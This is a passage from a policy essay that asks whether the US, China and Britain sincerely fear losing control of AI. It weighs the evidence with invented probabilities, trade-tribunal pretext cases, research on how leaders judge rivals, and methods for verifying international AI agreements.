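
### Can the theories be rescued?

Someone who believes that Beijing uses fear of AI to delay the leader can explain its hostility in several ways.

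The chip controls are the most reasonable explanation for Beijing's reaction, since even a laggard that wanted delay would refuse a slowdown on those terms. But Guo could have praised the slowdown while condemning the controls. And in June and July, before Amodei's essay set out its measures against China, Beijing passed up an easy chance to encourage the Americans who were already calling for slower development.

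Another explanation is that China thought it was catching up. Qi's article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and notes that models from the two countries had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. A government that believed these figures might refuse any freeze. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy under licence, because they are building their own supply, which would also suggest confidence. (He thinks they are many years behind in chips.)

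But this explanation weakens the theory, because a government that expects to overtake its rival has no reason to seek a slowdown by feigning alarm.

Beijing may have wanted the slowdown and hidden its support. Trump was already telling Americans that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, so Chinese praise would have hurt the cause. But if praise, silence and condemnation can all be ways of seeking delay, no public reaction from Beijing can count against the theory that it wanted the slowdown.

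Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to want or not want to delay America. Suppose also that Beijing would be hostile to the essay 30% of the time if it wanted delay and 90% of the time if it didn't. After a hostile reply, the observer should lower the probability that Beijing wants delay from 50% to 25%.

If the believer in delay adds that Beijing would be hostile 90% of the time to any slowdown that came with chip controls, the reply is not evidence either way, and the chance that Beijing seeks delay stays at 50%. But this amendment doesn't cover the summer's calls for a slowdown without chip controls. If a delay-seeking Beijing would have encouraged those calls 60% of the time, and an indifferent one 10% of the time, its silence lowers the chance to 31%.

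The believer could add that Beijing stays silent to avoid discrediting its allies. This second amendment returns the chance to 50%, but the two theories now predict the same public behaviour, so no future statement from Beijing could favour one over the other. The theory might still be true, but its defenders would need evidence other than Beijing's public statements, such as an internal document or an act that required a real sacrifice.

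A cynical explanation is easier to defend in the American case, but only as a theory about inflated fear of China, which gives up the claim that Washington feigns fear of uncontrollable AI. As the earlier discussion of leaders' motives suggested, a cynical leader would often do better to warn of a rival's misuse of AI than of runaway AI. This version predicts that the White House would dismiss loss of control and warn about China, which fits the events of November well. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

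Denial plausibly served both leaders. Trump may have wanted to protect investment and the American lead, and Xi may have wanted to protect China from controls. But these are motives for playing down concern, not for inflating it. If the White House had endorsed the essay, critics would have called the endorsement a pretext for containing China, and if Beijing had endorsed it, Americans would have called that a trick to catch up. The theory that governments simply follow their interests would have fitted those reactions equally well, because a government always has some interest that its position serves.

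Only versions that rule something out are worth keeping. The claim that Beijing will encourage any call for Americans to slow down now looks unlikely, because it conflicts with what happened in both the summer and September. The claim that Beijing judges a slowdown by its effect on China's position still fits those events, and it implies that an American offer without chip controls would get a noticeably warmer reply. The Trump administration has had no reason to make such an offer, because it doesn't want a slowdown.

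## What evidence separates sincere concern from feigned concern?

An observer can explain almost any government act as either sincere or deceitful, so an act's value as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the government were sincere than if it were feigning concern.

Suppose an observer starts at even odds (a 50% chance) that a government's fear of losing control of AI is sincere. For each piece of evidence, the observer divides the probability that a sincere government would produce it by the probability that a feigning one would, then multiplies the odds by the result. The probabilities in this table are invented.

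| Evidence, in order | Chance if sincere | Chance if feigning | Odds of sincerity afterwards | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | 95% | 85% | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| Warnings in internal orders | 60% | 20% | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| A limit on its own laboratories, with nothing asked in return | 30% | 5% | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Public warnings are the easiest evidence to find and the least useful, because governments feigning concern issue them nearly as often as sincere ones do. Most sincere governments in the example never limit their own laboratories, but such a limit is still the strongest evidence of sincerity because a government feigning concern would so rarely accept one.

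The absence of a sacrifice is much weaker evidence than the presence of one. If the government had issued both kinds of warning and then left its laboratories alone, the estimated probability that its concern was sincere would fall only from 77% to 71%, since 70% of sincere governments would have left them alone too.

The answer also depends on how likely the observer thought sincerity was before seeing the evidence. Someone who started at 10% would end at 69% after all three pieces of evidence, so two careful people could look at the same facts and still disagree.

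Multiplying in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among sincere governments, and among feigning ones, those that produce one piece are no more likely than the rest to produce another. This may well be false, because a government that limits its laboratories has to send orders, and the orders will probably mention the danger. If every limit came with such orders, seeing the orders as well as the limits would add nothing, and the right answer would be 87% instead of 95%.

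Counting the same evidence more than once causes a similar error. If three newspapers report the same leaked order, an observer who counts it three times would reach 97% confidence before hearing of any limit, although one order justifies only 77%.

The example also leaves out inflated concern. A government that privately put the danger at 2% but talked as though it were 20% would also write internal warnings, and might accept a small limit. To detect the exaggeration, an observer would have to compare the size of the government's sacrifices with the size of its claims, which is harder than checking whether it has made any sacrifices.

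### Five tests, and how to cheat them

Good evidence comes from situations in which a sincere government and a feigning one would want different things, such as when expressing alarm no longer benefits the government. Tsarist Russia, for example, lost interest in arms limits once they would have hurt it. A government that was really afraid would normally keep warning about the problem and spending money on it after its warnings had begun to annoy allies or lose votes.

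A patient feigner could do the same for a while, because speeches are cheap and dropping the subject at the first inconvenience would look suspicious. Budgets and staff are harder to keep up for show. (A sincere government can also fail this test, if new research persuades it that the danger is smaller than it thought.)

Another test is to compare private words with public ones. Historians could do this for the Baruch Plan because they had Molotov's cables to Stalin. Without such papers, the nearest substitute is what a government tells its own officials and companies. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes AI to its own people.

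The two countries' documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk that Siddiqui and colleagues tracked, except privacy. The researchers were looking for topics that the two governments could usefully discuss, not trying to detect deception. But someone could add the declarations that the study left out and check whether either government warns foreigners of dangers that it rarely mentions at home.

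A government feigning concern could appear sincere by writing internal documents that it expected to leak. It could also keep the deception to a handful of leaders and let honest officials write memos expressing real fear, even though the policy was insincere. A mismatch between private and public statements can have an innocent cause, such as a wish to avoid panic.

A rival can test a government's concern more actively by offering what the government says it wants without the benefit the rival suspects it of seeking. Washington could offer Beijing a joint slowdown that preserved the American lead. Beijing could offer Washington inspections that addressed the dangers American officials cite to justify chip controls, in exchange for ending the controls. A government feigning concern should find such an offer unattractive.

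A government feigning concern might accept a proposed agreement if it expected the agreement to collapse, or agree in principle and then argue about the details for years. A working agreement is therefore much better evidence of sincere concern than a friendly reply. Refusals are ambiguous too, since a frightened government may not trust the other side to keep its word.

Observers can also look at whether the government binds itself, which is the idea behind costly signals. A government feigning concern would do best to choose a limit that doesn't restrict it. For example, a ban on models ten times larger than the country's biggest data centre could train would not affect it for some time, but would still make a good headline. The government could also accept a strict limit if nobody could inspect whether it complied.

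The last test is whether a government applies the same standard to its own companies and its allies as to its rivals. An AI system that escaped human control would be dangerous whoever had built it, so a government that fears this should worry about an ally's laboratory as well as a rival's. A government feigning concern could get around this test with a rule that treats everyone equally on paper but mainly burdens foreigners, as trade judges have seen many rules do.

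### How tribunals look for a pretext

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets each member decide how strictly to protect itself. But a member breaks the rules if it treats comparable risks very differently without good reason and this results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body applied this rule to a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones more widely, had complained about the ban. Europe meanwhile let farmers feed piglets carbadox, a known carcinogen.

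A panel had concluded that the ban was protectionism in disguise. Its reasons included the size of the gap between the two policies, Europe's beef surplus and European farmers' lower use of the hormones before the ban. The Appellate Body agreed that Europe couldn't justify the gap, but it overturned the finding of disguise. Documents from the period showed how anxious Europeans had been about cancer and a black market in veterinary drugs, and the ban applied to European farmers too.

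Europe still lost, because it had no risk assessment that adequately supported the ban. In effect, the judges found the fear sincere but the case for it too weak. People who argue about whether a government is feigning concern tend to overlook that possibility.

Australia did worse later that year. To keep out fish diseases, it had banned fresh, chilled and frozen Pacific salmon, but it admitted herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which seemed to be at least as risky. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld a finding that this was a disguised restriction on trade. Several signs together persuaded it:

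- The difference in treatment was arbitrary.
- It was also large, since Australia banned one product and tolerated the others.
- Australia had no adequate risk assessment, which the judges called a strong indication that health was not the real concern.
- A draft report in 1995 had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions. The final report in 1996 recommended keeping the ban, and nobody explained the change.
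- The panel doubted that Australia controlled the movement of salmon within its own borders as strictly, although this carried little weight.

The panel had also counted discrimination between salmon and the other fish as a separate factor, but the Appellate Body rejected it because it only repeated the arbitrary difference in treatment. For the same reason, an observer should count a leaked order once, even if several newspaper stories report it.

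Both cases depended on a comparison that is much harder to make for AI. Experts could say that bait herring was at least as risky as salmon, but nobody can say with similar confidence that an American model and a Chinese one are equally likely to escape control. The judges' interest in risk assessments is easier to apply to AI. A government that warned of runaway AI for years without funding any research on it would closely resemble Australia in the salmon case.

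A security exception in World Trade Organization (WTO) rules lets members do what they consider necessary to protect their "essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The first panel to interpret this exception (WTO, 2019) heard a complaint from Ukraine about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its own security.

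The panel disagreed. It held that a government must use the exception in good faith and can't escape its obligations by relabelling commercial interests as security interests. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government must describe what it is protecting. Its measures must also meet a "minimum requirement of plausibility".

Russia passed the panel's test even though the evidence showed that the limits it imposed in 2016 were a direct response to Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel considered the agreement only part of the explanation, and the conflict between the two countries made a security motive plausible.

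A government that feigns concern competently would meet this standard nearly as often as a sincere one, so the standard mostly catches clumsy pretexts. In 1951, for example, the United States restricted dairy imports under a law citing its essential security interests. Canada's representative thought it obvious that imported cheese had little to do with national security, and the United States eventually admitted that the measure broke the rules. More recently, in December 2022, the United States failed in four attempts to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs on security grounds, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

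That same month China brought a complaint, DS615, against the American chip controls. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes China's argument that the controls are "a disguised restriction on trade" with political and economic motives. China cites the 2018 American law on technological leadership. It also says the United States controls 2,800 items, while international agreements cover about 1,800. China has amended its complaint three times, but no panel has yet heard the case.

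In January 2025 China added that American rules presumed approval for exports to some other countries but usually denied licences to blacklisted Chinese organisations. This looks like Australia's treatment of salmon and herring, but it is less suspicious because American officials say they fear the Chinese military, which justifies treating China differently. If they had defended the controls by arguing that nobody can control advanced AI, leniency towards other countries would be hard to explain.

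Jaffe thinks the legal question is surprisingly close. The Russian case suggests that the United States would easily meet the plausibility requirement. But the United States is not at war with China, so if it relied on an emergency in international relations, it would have to describe its security interests more precisely than Russia did. An older case is more encouraging for the United States. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls against Eastern Europe, and 17 countries voted against the complaint while only Czechoslovakia voted for it.

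Judges can learn much more when they can read a government's files. In 2018 the American commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided that the 2020 census should ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in elections. In the case that followed, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York*, judges received more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

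Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested he was thinking about voting rights at the time. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Ross's department tried to get a request from Homeland Security and from an immigration office before Ross himself approached the attorney general. The Justice Department finally asked for the data, but declined to discuss other ways of getting them.

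That refusal resembles turning down terms once the side benefits are removed. Officials who needed better data would probably have wanted to hear about the alternatives.

In 2019 the court concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". It also said that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because a government had unstated ones too, so a concern can stand even if it is also convenient. The court found that the evidence could support a citizenship question, which means a policy can be defensible even when the reason given for it is contrived.

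The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext* (2019) recounts that Trump at first vowed to include the citizenship question in the census despite the Court's ruling, then gave up. He briefly kept pursuing the policy after the Court had rejected the official reason for it, as one would expect if that reason were a pretext.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that political opponents can easily accuse a government of pretext. His worry applies even more to rival states, because no court makes them prove their accusations or requires the accused state to disclose its files.

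### China, the United States and Britain

None of the three governments has published the internal papers that would show what its leaders believe about AI, so observers have to rely on what officials tell audiences at home and what those officials do. The table applies the tests to China's and Britain's warnings about loss of control. For the United States, it applies them to warnings about Chinese AI instead, because the president dismisses loss of control.

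| Test | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern persists when it stops paying | Unclear, because alarm still wins China standing abroad | Yes, across two administrations, though the warnings still serve the American lead | Mostly, since work on controlling AI continued after Washington lost interest |
| Private words match public ones | No verdict, but officials give similar warnings at home | No verdict | No verdict |
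| Accepts terms without side benefits | Partly: it joined talks without obvious chip relief | No suitable offer so far | No suitable offer so far |
| Binds itself | Strictly on content, hardly at all on loss of control | Gives up some chip sales, but a government that only wanted a lead would too | Pays for research, but has no AI law |
| Same standard for its own firms and friends | Weak on its own developers | No, but its stated fear concerns China | Asks the same of everyone, at little cost to itself |

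In China, the internet regulator warned in September of "extreme loss of control", and Xue Lan called for people to stay involved when models improve themselves. Both statements sound like fear of runaway AI.

The regulator was commenting on an American company's accident, which a government has good reason to publicise whether or not it is afraid. Xue's statement is more informative because the limit he proposed would also apply to Chinese laboratories, which are as intent on building superintelligence as American ones, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. But Xue advises the government and can't impose the limit himself.

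Suppose a sincere Chinese government would be 1.25 times as likely as a feigning one to make each of two statements. If the statements were independent, together they would raise a 50% estimate that its concern is sincere to 61%. If both followed one official line, they would count as a single piece of evidence and raise the estimate only to 56%.

Xi has spoken in similar terms. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a visit in July 2026, quotes his call at the Shanghai conference for better safeguards against loss of control. Many foreigners heard that speech, but Xi had also discussed the subject at a study session for the Party's top leaders. The podcast's host judges the cynical reading, that Xi means control over society, to be incomplete rather than wrong.

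China has also slowed its own AI industry. According to The Cognitive Revolution, officials kept Chinese companies from launching rivals to ChatGPT for about six months in 2023 while the government wrote standards. But those standards were mainly about political content, so the delay is better evidence that the government feared what chatbots would say than that it feared losing control of them.

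In March 2026, officials banned state workers from using a popular AI agent, a program that can act on a user's behalf. This comes closer to evidence of sincere concern because it restricted the government itself and applied to software that acts on its own, although the stated danger was leaked data.

The clearest gap is in how Beijing treats its own developers. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but that most of the difference disappears when OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded. Its host suggests, sympathetically, that Chinese companies failed to publish the safety plans they promised in Seoul because setting standards in China is the government's job. If so, the lack of binding standards for loss of control reflects more on Beijing than on the companies.

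Chinese rules also apply mainly to AI services, not to the models behind them. Officials seem comfortable with open models partly because they believe they could remove a dangerous one from China's internet, but they couldn't remove copies abroad. A government that was very worried about runaway AI would presumably worry about those copies, but officials may have overlooked them, as the podcast's host thinks.

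This evidence fits a government that takes loss of control seriously but ranks it below several other concerns. It fits much less well with a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, because such a government would have little reason to raise it with its own leaders. The tests can't measure how much China's public statements exaggerate its private estimate of the danger.

For the United States, the tests modestly favor a real fear of Chinese military AI over a pretext. Washington also openly wants a lead, and nobody has made an offer that would show which aim matters more to it. Its treatment of Chinese safety researchers fits this fear. In March 2025 it blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, which AI Frontiers expected to discourage technical exchanges. A government that put loss of control first would probably have protected those exchanges,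 while one that mainly feared the Chinese military might not have cared.

The administration's calm about loss of control is harder to judge. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, American officials hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI. Their priority was a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. That is more effort than one would expect if they thought the risk was a hoax, though they may have wanted to talk mainly about terrorists and hackers. Without internal papers, the tests can't show whether the White House is more worried than Trump says or his officials disagree with him.

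Britain has the best record on persistence because it has kept funding research on controlling AI. It also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, the sort of risk assessment that Europe and Australia lacked in their trade disputes. The funding and the report are evidence that some British officials believe in the danger, though neither required Britain to restrain a company.

The tests do not yet show whether Burnham's concern is sincere. His warning is only days old, and the compact he wants would be easy for Britain to keep because it has few leading developers. His alarm will be most useful to him in 2027, when Britain leads the G20. His government's spending on the problem in 2028 will be better evidence than anything he says before then.

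## How often do observers misjudge a rival, and what do mistakes cost?

Nobody knows how often governments misjudge a rival's sincerity. To count the mistakes, a researcher would have to know what the rival really believed, and historians still aren't sure what Soviet leaders believed in 1983. But in studies of how officials and voters make such judgements, few of them weighed evidence as evenly as the five tests require.

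### What leaders notice and what intelligence services count

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). Her 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, covers the same three cases: how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the Carter administration judged the Soviet Union, and how the second Reagan administration judged the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev.

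Some theories predict that officials judge a rival by its costly actions, such as joining a binding treaty or withdrawing from a foreign war. Others predict that they judge it by its military strength. Yarhi-Milo found that what she calls selective attention explained the evidence better. Leaders relied on vivid impressions and on evidence that suited their own theories, while intelligence services relied on whatever they were best at measuring. *Summary and Implications*, the book's concluding chapter, reports that selective attention also explained the evidence better than the rival's military doctrine did.

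The most vivid evidence usually came from meeting the other leader. After his first talks with Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain told his sister that Hitler seemed like a man who would keep his word. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Reagan's private meetings with Gorbachev did a lot to convince him that Soviet intentions had changed, and that impression proved reliable.

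Actions that required large sacrifices from a rival often failed to persuade officials. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still thought it was set on expansion after Gorbachev had made major concessions. Neither changed his mind while in office. An official who expects deceit can dismiss almost any reassuring act as a trick or as something the rival needed to do for its own economy.

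Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. In April 1938, Britain's Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, because the German army would then be at its most efficient. The attaché was right, but both forecasts inferred Germany's actions from its army's capabilities, and the war dates they implied were more than two years apart.

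American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred intentions from those estimates. They also had trouble contradicting a president who knew the other leader. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of intelligence, recalled deferring to Carter on what Leonid Brezhnev would do next because Carter, unlike Turner, had met him.

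If officials judge concern about AI in the same way, an American president will trust impressions of Xi formed in face-to-face meetings, and the intelligence agencies will count Chinese chips and data centres. Neither is good evidence of whether Beijing fears losing control of AI. A practised politician can fake worry in private as well as in public, and a frightened government that distrusted its rival might build data centres as quickly as a calm one.

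Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether the observers were right, so her work can't show that relying on personal impressions is a mistake. Her cases are also all democracies judging dictatorships, because dictatorships rarely open their archives. They therefore provide little evidence about how Beijing judges Washington. And the officials she studied were asking whether a rival planned to expand, not whether it sincerely feared a technology.

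### Do costly signals work on the people who receive them?

Experiments can separate the effect of a signal from everything else that happens in a crisis. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary a detail of a story and compare the answers. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran one in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* on decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and on members of the public.

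Both tying hands and sinking costs affected people's judgments of how resolved the state in the story was. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained some of the difference, while their military and political experience did not. If this is true of AI, a government can't guard against misreading a rival simply by appointing veterans. The same Chinese act might also persuade one American administration but not the next.

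*Tying Hands* measured what people thought, while *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* examined what they did in three controlled experiments on sunk costs. Participants randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but recipients of the signal did not back down as the senders expected. The two sets of results are compatible because someone can believe that an opponent is determined and still refuse to back down. Beijing might likewise accept that an American slowdown was sincere and still keep building AI.

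Governments may also send this kind of signal much less often than theorists suppose. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) found almost no clear cases among the examples that international relations scholars usually cite.

If even sincere governments rarely limit their own laboratories, the absence of a limit is weaker evidence of insincerity than in the earlier example, where 30% of sincere governments and 5% of feigning ones set limits. If those figures were 3% and 0.5%, an observer who saw no limit should lower a 50% estimate of sincerity only to about 49%.

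These experiments all concern resolve, a state's willingness to stand firm in a dispute. A government that slows its laboratories is trying to show fear, which observers may find harder to recognise than resolve in a rival, particularly one whose power they fear.

### The same proposal under another name

People also judge a proposal by who made it. In the 1980s the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, with colleagues, asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Among those told the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed analysts and 44% of those told it came from Gorbachev. Psychologists call this effect reactive devaluation.

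The American pedestrians had little personally at stake, but Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested people living through a conflict. In the first of their three studies, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

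The second study also found that Israeli Arabs and hawkish Israeli Jews thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while dovish Jews did not. The hawks devalued a proposal from their own government, so the "other side" may be a political opponent at home. Trump's quarrel with Anthropic could have affected his response to the slowdown essay in the same way.

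In the third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. This could easily happen with AI, where people might see a phrase such as "human control" as a safeguard if an ally proposed it but as a trap if a rival did.

A lower rating isn't always a mistake. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, it is reasonable for them to consider who supports it. Suppose plans come in four equally common kinds: those that help both countries, only yours, only your rival's, or neither. Your own government puts forward only plans that help your country. Your rival puts forward only plans that help *it*, and half of those do nothing for you. Before reading a word, you should be 100% confident that your government's plan helps you and only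 50% confident that your rival's does. (Once you fully understand the terms, the author's name should stop mattering.)

The discount makes most sense when one side's gain is the other's loss. A joint limit on AI only partly fits that description, because losing control of the technology would hurt both countries. A Chinese official would have good reason to check an American plan for its effect on China's position, but much less reason to doubt its safety measures just because Americans wrote them.

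Reactive devaluation also suggests an easy remedy, which is to change who makes the proposal. Sheehan and Zhuang thought that Chinese doubts about a slowdown might weaken if someone other than Amodei proposed it. A panel of scientists from several countries, or a host such as Britain, could put forward terms that neither Washington nor Beijing could accept from the other. The experiments support this only modestly, because they measured the opinions of people who would never have to negotiate, while a government has staff who can work through the terms.

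### Two mistakes and their price

An observer can trust a government that is feigning concern or dismiss one that is sincere. Chamberlain wrongly believed that Hitler wanted peace. American intelligence agencies may have wrongly dismissed sincere concern in 1984.

In 1983, Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and a NATO exercise called Able Archer seems to have worried some Soviet commanders. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990, a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence and decided the fear had probably been real. Historians still disagree about how frightened Moscow was, but if the board was right, the agencies had dismissed as propaganda a sincere fear that could have led to nuclear war.

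A government that wrongly trusts a rival usually finds out, because the rival eventually breaks its word. If it dismisses a sincere rival instead, there is no agreement to break, and it may never learn that it was wrong. Officials who learn only from the mistakes they can see will therefore become too suspicious.

To decide whether to accept a deal, an observer has to weigh the two mistakes against each other. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is sincere and will keep the agreement. Let *B* be the gain from a deal with a sincere rival, and *L* the loss from a deal with a feigner who cheats, both measured against having no deal. The deal is worth accepting if

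*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 30, the observer needs to be more than 75% confident that the rival is sincere. If inspections cut the loss to 5, the threshold falls to 33%. An observer who is 60% confident would expect to lose 6 from the deal without inspections and gain 4 with them.

Catching cheats early can reduce the loss. In the earlier example of a half-speed slowdown, a cheating laggard gained six months on the leader in a year. If *L* is 30 for those six months, each month of lead is worth 5. Inspectors who exposed the cheating after two months would cut the loss from 30 to 5, because the leader would lose only one month of lead.

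The table shows how the threshold changes with other invented values.

| Situation | *B* | *L* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Inspections that catch cheating early | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| The same inspections, but they leak secrets worth 2 | 8 | 7 | 47% |
| No inspections, but AI is more dangerous than the observer had thought | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| No inspections, and both stakes are ten times larger | 100 | 300 | 75% |

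High stakes alone don't determine whether to sign an agreement with a rival, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss, as the last row shows. People sometimes cite the stakes in AI as a reason not to risk trusting a rival, and sometimes as a reason not to risk going without an agreement. Someone who thinks AI could destroy both countries will put *B* very high, while someone who thinks it will decide which of them rules the other will put *L* very high. These two people could agree about Beijing's sincerity and still disagree about whether to sign.

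Each government also has its own threshold for how confident it must be in the other's sincerity before it accepts a deal. If both were sincere, but each was only 60% confident that the other was, both would refuse a deal that required 75% confidence.

Starting with a small deal doesn't avoid the problem, because a state needs exactly the same confidence to accept a deal with a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the loss. A small deal does let each side learn at low risk how the other behaves, although a patient feigner would keep the small promises and break the large one. In one version of this difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, a state's behavior now may reveal little about what it would do once AI had made it much stronger.

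### What inspectors could check

Inspections can limit what a government gains by lying about its beliefs, even though they can't show what those beliefs are. The observer then doesn't need to be as sure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys what inspectors might be able to check. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors such agreements, but they were frank about the gaps. They assumed that governments strongly wanted an agreement and that any cheats would have the resources of a state.

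| What a rival would want to know | How inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI chips are | Visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras | Governments have to let inspectors in, and smuggled chips escape the count |
| Where they are, without visits | Chips prove their own location by answering signals from known servers | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could fake its location |
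| Whether known chips are training a very large model | Check records of what the chips did, or limit the connections between them | A cheat could spread the training over many small sites |
| Whether a safety test used the real model | Run the test on secure hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved | Existing chips may not withstand attack by a state, and the tests themselves are immature |

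Counting chips is the most practical of these because inspectors could start immediately. It works best with tracking, since few companies make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

The operator of a data centre could keep a register of everything its chips did, as evidence that it hadn't trained a forbidden model. Inspectors would rerun some of the recorded jobs to check that the register was accurate, then work out whether enough chip time was unaccounted for to hide a large training run. The inspectors would need a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

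Restricting the connections between chips would be simpler. Engineers might wire 128 chips together with fast links but connect the group to the outside only through slow ones. The group could still answer users' questions, which involves sending small amounts of text, but it couldn't efficiently join a training run, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code, and the method requires only minor changes to existing technology.

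Another approach would add a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to record what the chip was doing without revealing the details. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

The hardest cheating to catch would be a training run spread across many sites. Several groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a run that none could manage alone, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on the size of training runs would become looser every year. The limit also would not cover improvements that developers make after the main training. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that governments may need to control those too.

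Insiders could help with almost all of these problems. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and arms-control inspectors have long used them. But an engineer in a one-party state would take a much greater risk by talking to foreign inspectors than an engineer in California would, so these methods would probably expose American cheating more readily than Chinese.

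Most of the methods in their report needed years of research before use. But they judged that sufficiently motivated governments could probably verify many agreements at short notice by using physical access in place of the missing technology. A government that called for a slowdown but refused all access would be rejecting the only form of verification already available. It might be sincere and worried about espionage, but without access its rival would have to be 75% confident rather than 33%.

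Scher and Thiergart note that chip export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. A government that sincerely wanted a verified slowdown would therefore have some reason to control chip sales to countries outside the agreement.

The most ambitious alternative to trust is to make cheating impossible. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that makes it very difficult or impossible for a state to break its promise. For example, a country that destroyed chips in front of foreign inspectors couldn't use those chips to cheat, whatever its leaders secretly wanted.

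### Useful agreements with insincere partners

The threshold rule assumes that every feigner will cheat, but a government may keep an agreement it never wanted, and a slowdown makes AI safer even if one side's leaders think the danger is imaginary. Suppose half of all feigners would comply because a breach would embarrass them or harm them in some other way. If sincere governments always comply, an observer who thinks the rival is equally likely to be sincere or feigning could expect compliance 75% of the time, which is exactly the threshold when *B* is 10 and *L* is 30.

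Something like this may have happened with nuclear missiles in Europe. In November 1981 Reagan offered not to deploy new American missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range ones, a proposal that became known as the zero option. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, later called it absurd to expect Moscow to give up missiles it had already built in return for the cancellation of American ones that weren't yet in place. Many observers thought that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed the idea, wanted an offer that Moscow would refuse. Moscow did refuse, and when the first American missiles arrived in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

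In 1987 Gorbachev accepted a broader version, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and monitored the gates of a missile plant in each country. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

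Washington had publicly offered the zero option for years, so objecting when Moscow finally accepted would have been awkward. Gorbachev could accept the offer without first settling what American officials had meant by it in 1981, because the missiles were easy to count and inspectors could see them being cut up. But the case doesn't prove that insincere offers turn into good agreements. Reagan himself seems to have disliked nuclear weapons intensely, whatever Perle wanted, and the Soviet Union had a new leader with new aims.

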